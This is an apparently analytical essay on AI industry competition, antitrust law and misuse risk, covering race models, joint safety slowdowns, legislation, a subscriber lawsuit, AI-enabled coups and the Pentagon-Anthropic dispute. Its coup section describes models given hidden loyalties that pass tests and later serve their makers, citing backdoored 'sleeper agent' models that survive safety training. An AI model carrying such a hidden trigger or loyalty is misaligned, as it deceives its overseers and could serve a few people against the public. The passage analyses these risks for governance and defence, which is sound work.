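The companies with the strongest models tend to score best on the index, which fits the experiment in which people who were behind took more risks. But the leaders also have more money for safety staff, and the index relies mainly on public information, so it rewards companies that publish a lot. It covers much besides misuse, including military contracts and whistleblower protection. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, so management decisions seem to matter as well as competitive pressure.

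The companies' shared weaknesses may be better evidence of how competition affects safeguards than their ranking is. None of the nine ran a trial with human volunteers to measure how much its flagship model would help an attacker, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Both take time and could produce an unwelcome result just before a launch. Competition is a plausible reason even the best companies skip them, though a monopolist might also skip them if nobody required them.

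FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that part of the gap would be easy to close, because its proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that competing developers already use. If some companies can use these defences while competing for the lead, competition does not force the others to do without them. A legal minimum would also remove most of the advantage of skipping such defences, since every company it covered would bear similar costs.

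### What antitrust action would change

The race models seem to be a reason not to take antitrust action against large developers. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage mergers, which merger control restricts. But antitrust action does not always increase the number of developers.

Forcing a company to sell its cloud business would leave the number of AI developers unchanged, because the same team would build the same model for a different owner. Blocking a merger between two developers preserves a rival that would otherwise have disappeared. Splitting one developer in two adds a rival. In the race model, this is the most dangerous way to add one, because both halves start with the same AI model and much of the same knowledge. If a leader that was 0.4 ahead and chose a safety level of 0.8 were split, the two halves would have no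 gap between them, and the formula D/e would give a safety level of zero.

In practice each half would also have fewer chips and staff, so both might lose some of their lead over the other companies. Gan's calculations do not show what would happen in that case, because Gan gives every added company its own full supply of computing power. Gan cites a closer comparison by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who kept the industry's total resources fixed and found that dividing them among more companies led to a shift towards speed.

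An extra rival adds less risk when there are already many. Under the assumptions used in the table of race results, and with every team's capability public, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%, while going from five to six raises it only from 67% to 72%. The White House adviser Ryan Baasch counted at least five frontier laboratories in March, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai were soon close behind. American antitrust law has little effect on the Chinese developers, so allowing American companies to merge would not end the race.

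A change of owner could still affect safeguards, because a large parent company has more to lose in a lawsuit and can pay for safety work out of other profits, while an independent developer depends on selling its models. The safety scores give this idea little support, since Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell AI, score higher than the AI divisions of Google, Meta and Alibaba.

Two developers might also mind losing to each other less if the same investor held large stakes in both. In the two-team race, when the leader is 0.1 ahead, halving e (how much each team minds losing) from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Regulators usually object to shared ownership because it weakens competition. If they ordered the investor to sell one of the stakes, this safety benefit would be lost even though the number of developers stayed the same.

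Open publication could change the race more than either kind of order. Gan calculates that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The calculation also omits attackers. Publication could make accidents less likely by slowing the race, but still raise the risk of misuse by giving more people access to dangerous methods.

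## Whether antitrust law prevents cooperation on safety

In the race models, developers take fewer risks when a common rule slows them all. American companies that agreed on such a rule among themselves might break antitrust law. Smaller forms of cooperation, such as warning a competitor about a dangerous user, are probably lawful, but a cautious company lawyer may still advise against them.

### What American law forbids

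Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A company that acts alone makes no agreement, so Section 1 does not stop it from delaying or canceling its own model. When competitors make an agreement, courts apply one of two tests.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering their benefits. Price fixing is the standard example, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court did not automatically condemn limits on output, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. The Court instead examined the effects of the limits,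 and it still ruled against them.

Safety may not count as a benefit under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that courts seem unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. He adds that judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

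Exchanging information can also be illegal, even if nobody fixes a price. Companies that know one another's prices and launch dates can compete less hard without agreeing to do so. Details of an attack are much less useful for this, so the legal risk depends largely on what companies share.

A losing company normally pays three times the damage it caused. In a hypothetical case, ten million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made six months of service worth 5% less. Each customer lost only $6, but the total loss is $60 million and the award is $180 million.

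### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing reports of misuse carries the least legal risk. A company could tell its rivals which accounts it had banned for seeking help with a weapon, and how those users had disguised their requests. Suppose that each of five companies has an independent 60% chance of catching an attacker who tries them one after another. The attacker has about a 92% chance of getting help from at least one of them (1 − 0.6^5). If the first company to catch the attacker could alert the others in time, that would fall to 40%, the chance that the first company approached misses the attacker. The benefit would be smaller if the attacker could return under a new identity, and would disappear if an open-weight model could provide the same help.

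Such reports contain little that would help companies coordinate prices. The main danger is that companies go on to discuss product plans, or use a shared list of banned users to shut out a legitimate customer.

Shared safety tests are somewhat riskier under antitrust law because testers may need access to unreleased models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this choice. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from rivals, so the choice is weak evidence for that explanation.

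The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the government limit their liability to actual damages. In the chatbot example, the award would be $60 million instead of $180 million. Felstead thinks carefully drafted safety projects could qualify. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* considers the law generally unsuitable, because researchers who discover an urgent flaw have no time to draw up a formal contract. Both can be right, because companies have time for paperwork before a planned series of tests but not before an urgent warning.

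The legal risk rises sharply if companies agree not to release a model that falls below a shared standard, because each gives up some of its freedom to sell. Yet such an agreement could matter a great deal for preventing misuse. If several American companies have equally capable models, a foreign developer needs access to only one for distillation, so a company that restricts access alone gains little time for defenders. Just Security gives another example, in which companies want to give the government more time to examine new models than the 30 days in its voluntary review. Each might fear losing customers if it waited alone, but an agreement to wait together could look like a limit on output.

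A joint slowdown carries the highest antitrust risk. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett intended to make a slowdown depend on evidence. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how companies commit to a pause. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same independent auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product. A direct agreement between the companies is the most likely to work, because they would promise to pause, check on one another and penalise cheating. It is also the most likely to be illegal per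 se, and those terms would be a plaintiff's best evidence of an agreement to limit output.

### Evidence that companies held back

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win. This is plausible, because a lawyer who approves a conversation with a competitor takes a risk that the company may never reward. But Felstead's evidence is mainly that companies such as Anthropic have asked for legal clarity, and those companies would benefit from an exemption even if current law had not stopped them from doing anything.

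The evidence about distillation is better. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety. According to Just Security, he testified that antitrust concerns had made members very cautious about even discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. He also said distillation had helped narrow the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

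His testimony identifies a specific useful conversation that did not happen, which most accounts of deterrence do not. But he heads an industry body, and the companies may also have kept quiet to protect information about their customers and defences. The Just Security article, written by people who helped develop the legislation it recommends, acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Neither that article nor Felstead's two Lawfare articles cite an enforcement case against AI companies for sharing safety information.

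Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing, so the companies had evidently been worried about conduct that the agencies did not want to punish.

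The Frontier Model Forum shows that a good deal of cooperation is possible without a new law. It funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. It has published few details of how the agreement works, so outsiders cannot tell how often a warning from one member has helped another stop an attacker. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members, so attackers can turn to those companies instead.

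Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Companies often make a broader claim about antitrust than the evidence supports. Antitrust fears have probably delayed some cooperation against distillation and are a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, but there is much less evidence that they have stopped companies from warning one another about would-be bioterrorists.

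### How safety can become cover for collusion

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. Writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Madhavi Singh warns that the project could break antitrust law in two ways. The partners, which include some of the world's largest companies, might compete less if they exchange technical information and best practices. They might also have acted together to deny rivals something valuable, which courts can treat as illegal per se.

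Google, for example, could use the model to secure its browser before competing browser makers had the same chance. CrowdStrike was a partner while smaller security companies were left out. If an excluded company's products stayed vulnerable for longer, customers might move to the larger supplier, which could harm competition, and anyone still using the excluded products would be easier to attack.

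A court would have to determine who chose Glasswing's partners. American law generally lets one company choose its own customers, so the case against Glasswing would be weaker if Anthropic alone made the choice than if the partners helped decide whom to exclude. Anthropic has widened access since the launch, which reduces the harm to excluded companies but does not undo any head start the partners gained.

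Singh recalls that OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it without the large-scale harms it had feared. Companies could exaggerate a danger to justify keeping a product scarce. The danger from Mythos Preview was better documented, since the model had found flaws in widely used software, but a company can still use a real danger as an excuse for a restriction that lasts too long or excludes too many people.

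### From "Pacing the Frontier" to a lawsuit

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but no company did. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, more modestly asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An early count found 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. One of the OpenAI signers, Geoff Penington, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust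 issues.

On 3 September, five state legislators called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois. Companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would verify that they kept to it. The legislators saw this as a response to the slowness of government, not a replacement for government.

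An agreement on those terms would closely resemble the direct commitment that Felstead considers the most legally dangerous. The statement does not mention antitrust law, and a published request from legislators cannot protect companies from a federal lawsuit.

Nine days later Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that their subscriptions lose value when the companies agree to develop AI more slowly than competition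 would require.

According to the Associated Press, the subscribers also cite the July letter as an early step towards coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which is essentially what the July letter and part of Amodei's essay did.

To win, the subscribers will have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Executives who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting to provide more confidence in its safety, which could describe either independent work or the beginning of a joint plan. The subscribers must also show that they suffered a loss. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November will help the companies argue that they kept competing.

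As of early December, news outlets appear to have reported no ruling in the case. Even if the suit fails, it could make lawyers more cautious, because public statements about a slowdown led to it in less than a week. But the complaint concerns the speed of development, so the suit is weak evidence that sharing reports of misuse would bring a similar response.

### Remedies for misuse and for speed

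The quickest remedy would be guidance from the antitrust agencies. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They began a public inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines could state that companies may exchange warnings about attackers and run common tests, as long as they don't discuss prices or commercial plans.

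A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. These reviews often take months, but Singh notes that the department handled some faster during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. The department could use a review of Glasswing to limit what the partners share and how long their exclusive access lasts.

Guidance indicates how federal agencies are likely to act, but customers and state governments can still sue. Congress removed this risk for certain exchanges of cybersecurity threat information by exempting them from antitrust law in 2015, 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement. That delay was about three to five times as long as the 4 to 7 months by which AISI found that open models lag behind closed ones in hacking.

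The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, copies that approach. It covers weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways that create one of these dangers. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supports the bill, according to a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026).

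The U.S. Senate bill would protect shared warnings and agreements to delay development or release. To use the exemption, a company would have to prove that at most an "insubstantial" part of its conduct had served any purpose besides security. That requirement would deter some abuse, but a company might have to go through much of a lawsuit before a judge accepted its defence.

The bill guards against collusion more closely in its part on sharing information than in its part on joint delays. The part on sharing information expressly rules out price fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price information. The part on joint delays has no such list and sets no time limit. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the public could not read their notices. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger,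 for instance by letting a hostile government overtake American developers.

Gold reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Law360 reports that AI companies have also asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, although in his September essay Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Such a waiver might let companies compare test results, while an exemption for a slowdown would let them decide together when customers get better products.

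Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts AI companies' sincerity in seeking both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption but accept safety talks if they are properly structured.

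The government could instead organise the cooperation itself. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for federal officials to write guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence. Singh points to plans for a centre under the Department of Homeland Security that would help companies share information about AI threats. Felstead considers a binding law the cleanest way to arrange a slowdown. If Congress ordered every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring.

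| Remedy | What it would make safer legally | Main weakness | Bears mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or advance review | Sharing warnings, common tests | Customers and states can still sue | Misuse |
| Schiff bill, information sharing | Sharing warnings and technical help | The company must prove its purpose | Misuse |
| Schiff bill, joint delays | Holding back dangerous models, slower development | No approval beforehand and no time limit | Both |
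| Wider waiver | A joint slowdown | Companies could use it to avoid competition | Pace |
| Government-run coordination | Sharing or limits that officials organise or order | Depends on officials' skill and speed | Either, depending on its design |

For misuse, guidance combined with the information-sharing part of the Schiff bill would give companies most of what they need, with little risk to competition. A joint delay could also reduce misuse if it kept a dangerous model from attackers while defenders prepared. A general slowdown is much less suited to that purpose because it would also delay harmless improvements and leave existing open-weight models available.

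The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance. The Chamber did not publish the experts' names or a count, so the result indicates the range of expert opinion better than how common each view is.

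One expert recalled a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another wanted regulation instead of private agreements, because developers had shown that their incentives did not protect the public. A third feared that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. At least one accepted that explicit coordination might need an exemption. The experts were asked about the pace of AI, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they would view a narrow exemption for warnings about attackers.

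### European law

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows some that promote technical progress if consumers share the benefit and the restriction goes no further than necessary. A 2023 regulation gives special treatment to joint research, on the grounds that partners with complementary skills can develop better products sooner. Shared safety tests fit this reasoning more easily than an agreement to slow development.

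The EU's AI Act also reduces the need for private agreements because, as Felstead notes, it requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the dangers and report incidents. An American antitrust exemption would not bind European regulators, so companies that sell their models in both places would also need to satisfy EU law before they agreed to slow down.

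## Whether concentrated control is itself a misuse risk

Antitrust law exists mainly to protect customers from high prices and poor products. Some critics of the large AI developers have the more serious worry that the people who control the strongest models could use them to seize power. The industry letter on open weights only hinted at this. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

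A coup carried out with AI can be bloodless, so it is not necessarily a catastrophic misuse. But governments killed far more people than terrorists did in the twentieth century, and they needed many people's help to do it. A ruler who could replace those helpers with AI would be more dangerous.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this restraint if leaders used systems loyal only to them in place of people who might refuse.

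Suppose a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is about 0.5%. If AI replaced 40 of them, the chance would rise to about 35%. Real people watch one another, so a few early refusals or successes could sway the rest, but the example shows why replacing even part of a workforce matters.

The people who build a model could also give it a hidden loyalty. It would behave normally in tests, be deployed in an army or a ministry, and later act on its makers' behalf. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. The technical basis for hidden loyalties is fairly strong. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard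 safety training. But a loyalty that guides a model through an entire coup would be much harder to build than a response to a single trigger.

Davidson and colleagues also fear exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials could keep the best model for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else had a weaker one. They expect this danger to grow once AI automates AI research, because a small lead could then widen quickly.

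All of this depends on AI more capable than today's, and armies still consist mostly of people. The argument is therefore a reason to prepare for the danger, but it gives little basis for estimating its probability.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, and to monitor how their own staff use the models. Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, and developers would share their strongest systems with several independent groups. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

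Most of these measures apply to insiders, whom ordinary safeguards do little to stop. A filter or an account ban stops a terrorist who uses a closed model, but not an executive who can order an engineer to disable the safeguard. Publishing weights would not solve this. Outsiders could examine the published model for hidden loyalties, but an insider planning misuse would use an unpublished model, and could run far more copies of it than outsiders could run of the published one.

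### One central project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers proposals for the most concentrated arrangement, in which Western countries would combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a single project. AGI means AI that can do any cognitive task a person can.

A single project would have no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, since it would have no competitor to keep up with. It would probably work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies could, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. A government could reduce these effects by letting several companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But a government could abandon those rules more easily than competing companies could stop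 selling good products, because the companies need those sales to survive.

The case for a single project is that it would end racing between Western developers and might protect its weights better. Forethought doubts the gain would be large, because regulation could also reduce racing, and China might respond to a central project by speeding up its own.

The note tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but it calls this conclusion very uncertain and describes itself as a rough research note. It says the conclusion could change if, for example, governments could secure a single project but not several, or if the spread of extremely destructive technology were a greater danger than concentrated power. The note expresses doubt about the second possibility but does not model it, although the comparison between those two dangers matters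 most for catastrophic misuse.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily the answer can change. Suppose the leaders of each developer have a 1% yearly chance of attempting to seize power. Half the attempts succeed if there is one developer, but only 5% succeed if there are five, because rivals notice in time. Each developer also has an independent 5% yearly chance that someone steals its weights.

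| Yearly chance (invented numbers) | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| A successful seizure of power | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| A theft that leads to a catastrophic attack, if 1% of thefts do | 0.05% | 0.23% |
| Total | 0.55% | 0.48% |
| Total if 2% of thefts do | 0.60% | 0.70% |

Having five developers is slightly safer than having one if 1% of thefts lead to a catastrophe, but less safe if 2% do. Nobody knows any of these quantities well enough to tell which case applies.

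### More developers, more places to steal from

If each developer has a 5% chance per year of having its model weights stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 10% with two developers (1 − 0.95²) and 23% with five (1 − 0.95⁵). A leak by an employee or a company's decision to publish the weights would have the same effect.

The thefts might not be independent, because developers use much of the same software and one flaw could expose several of them at once. That would make the chance of at least one theft lower than 23%, though a single break-in might then yield several models.

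Developers also differ in how much a thief would gain from their weights. A thief gains little from weights that are no better than a free download. If open-weight models match a new capability after six months, the relevant risk is theft within those six months, which has a probability of about 12% with five developers. A longer gap between closed and open models makes theft more dangerous, so policies that delay open release make security at closed developers more important.

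A single project could spend more on security than any one of several developers. It would also be a more tempting target and might face serious attacks sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and staff to protect than several small developers combined. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the means and motive to keep trying. Terrorists and criminals are among the weaker thieves, so this favours a central project for preventing terrorism.

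Governments can also improve security without reducing the number of developers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, compared four ways of doing so:

- Compulsory standards, with inspections and government attempts to break in, would give the strongest protection and the best chance of stopping thieves backed by a state.
- Security conditions on sales to the federal government would cover only developers that want its business.
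- Certification run by the industry would probably have weaker standards, because companies could decline to take part.
- Voluntary cooperation would help only in particular areas and at particular companies.

These ratings come from interviews and from seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, not from measurements of thefts prevented. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could keep small companies out, so a security law might reduce the number of developers as effectively as a merger. That could be an acceptable trade-off for preventing misuse, because a developer that cannot afford to protect a dangerous model should not have one.

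### What antitrust remedies would change

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so large companies have an advantage. When GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition and counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4.

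They still thought that rising costs could reduce the number of developers. If each frontier developer needs $10 billion a year and customers together pay $50 billion, the market can support five developers of equal size. If costs triple while revenue only doubles, it can support three. A company with the best internal model may also use it to build the next one faster. This would be an economic form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, and it could leave one developer in control without any merger.

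Agencies can preserve rivals by blocking mergers, but a company can get much of what it wants from a rival without formally merging. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra recommend stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions beforehand, because the buyer may learn the target's secrets before a court can undo the deal. An agency that blocks the sale of a struggling developer should also ask who will protect the developer's model weights if it runs out of money.

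Separating cloud computing from model development would reduce cloud providers' power over AI developers. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle OpenAI, which it had begun to compete with. Separation would also make a coup slightly harder, because a plotter would need the cooperation of an independent cloud company. The main drawback is weaker security, because a developer separated from a rich parent company would have to pay for its own protection and keep its model weights on another company's machines.

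If a court broke up a developer, each half would be well placed to notice if the other abused its position, but would have a smaller security budget. If the smaller budgets raised the yearly chance of theft from 5% for the original company to 8% for each half, the chance of at least one theft in a year would triple to about 15%.

Courts seem more willing to order a company to share data than to break it up. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It had also proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search index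 and user data with qualified competitors. Both sides appealed.

The Google ruling is a useful precedent because competitors qualify for the remedy only if they meet security standards and pose no risk to national security. A court could set similar conditions for AI companies. But the remedy came almost five years after the government filed the case in October 2020. AI capabilities can spread from closed models to open ones within months, so an antitrust case would probably end long after the dangerous model's capabilities had become common.

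Search data are also much less dangerous than model weights. A rival has to do further work to improve its product with search data, but a company that receives weights gets the model's whole capability at once, and the weights could then be stolen from that company too. If a court made one developer share its best weights with four others, the chance of theft in the example would rise from 5% to 23%, and any thief would get the best model. Forethought suggests a milder rule to stop a leader from pulling too far ahead. The leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (adjusted for better methods) as its best one.

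It also suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access, through a programming interface, to models nearly as good as its best. This would spread the benefits without releasing the weights, and the developer could keep its filters and monitoring. Vipra and Korinek similarly propose treating dominant developers like public utilities and requiring them to serve customers equally. This duty would need an exception for vetting, or a developer might have to sell its strongest hacking tools to anyone who could pay.

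| Remedy | Number of companies with frontier weights | Security budgets | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a merger | Stays the same instead of falling | Stay separate; a struggling developer may cut spending | Customers keep an extra supplier |
| Separate cloud from models | No change | May fall if the model business loses a rich parent | Little direct change |
| Break up a developer | Rises | Divided between the new companies | May widen as they compete |
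| Force sharing of data | No immediate change; may rise as rivals improve | Little change | May widen later |
| Force sharing of weights | Rises with each recipient | Depend on the recipients | Widens through the recipients |
| Guarantee paid access | No change | Little change | Widens, with safeguards in place |

Guaranteed access looks like the best of these remedies against outside attackers, because it adds no copies of the weights. It protects least against the people in control, who could cut off access in a crisis. Merger control protects better against them by preserving rivals, and compulsory security standards could limit the added risk of theft. Korinek and Vipra accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, the benefits of a competitive market "may have to be sacrificed" for safety. That warning applies most clearly to forced sharing of frontier weights.

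### The state as a controller

Antitrust remedies restrain companies, not governments, and a government that gains control of the strongest models already has an army and a police force. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the most revealing case so far, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail.

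In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

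The two disputed uses are close to the mechanism Davidson and colleagues describe. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and mass surveillance could help a leader find opponents. But nothing in the dispute shows that officials planned to seize power, and they asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic's position also faces a democratic objection, because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

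The case also shows that a developer has little control over a closed model once the state has it, much as with an open-weight model. Anthropic could not technically enforce its written restrictions on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, or see directly how the Pentagon used it. A monitoring system scored the risk of each request, but it could not block any requests, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

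Courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that officials had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a supply chain risk label imposed under a different law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for the decision. One of the three judges dissented.

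At a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every current model is somewhat unpredictable, so on this reasoning distrust may be the deciding factor. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

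If the ruling stands, other developers will have more reason to comply with Pentagon demands. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that companies would risk punishment for refusing them. The label is formally a security measure, but Anthropic had already passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work. Security conditions on federal sales, one of the options RAND compared, would therefore need safeguards against being used to punish disagreement.

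Competition between developers makes it harder for any one of them to restrain the state. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If each developer has an independent 50% chance of refusing an improper request, a government that depends on one developer has a 50% chance of getting what it wants, while a government that can ask five has a 97% chance. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, as Davidson and colleagues intend, but it does not protect the public against the government. That protection has to come from legislatures, courts and officials who can refuse.

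The same applies to official control over new models, such as the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the voluntary review before release. Such powers can keep a dangerous model from terrorists, but they could also let a few officials use a model that they deny to everyone else. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring reviewers to log everything they do with an unreleased model, and by letting inspectors who do not answer to the president examine both the logs and the model.
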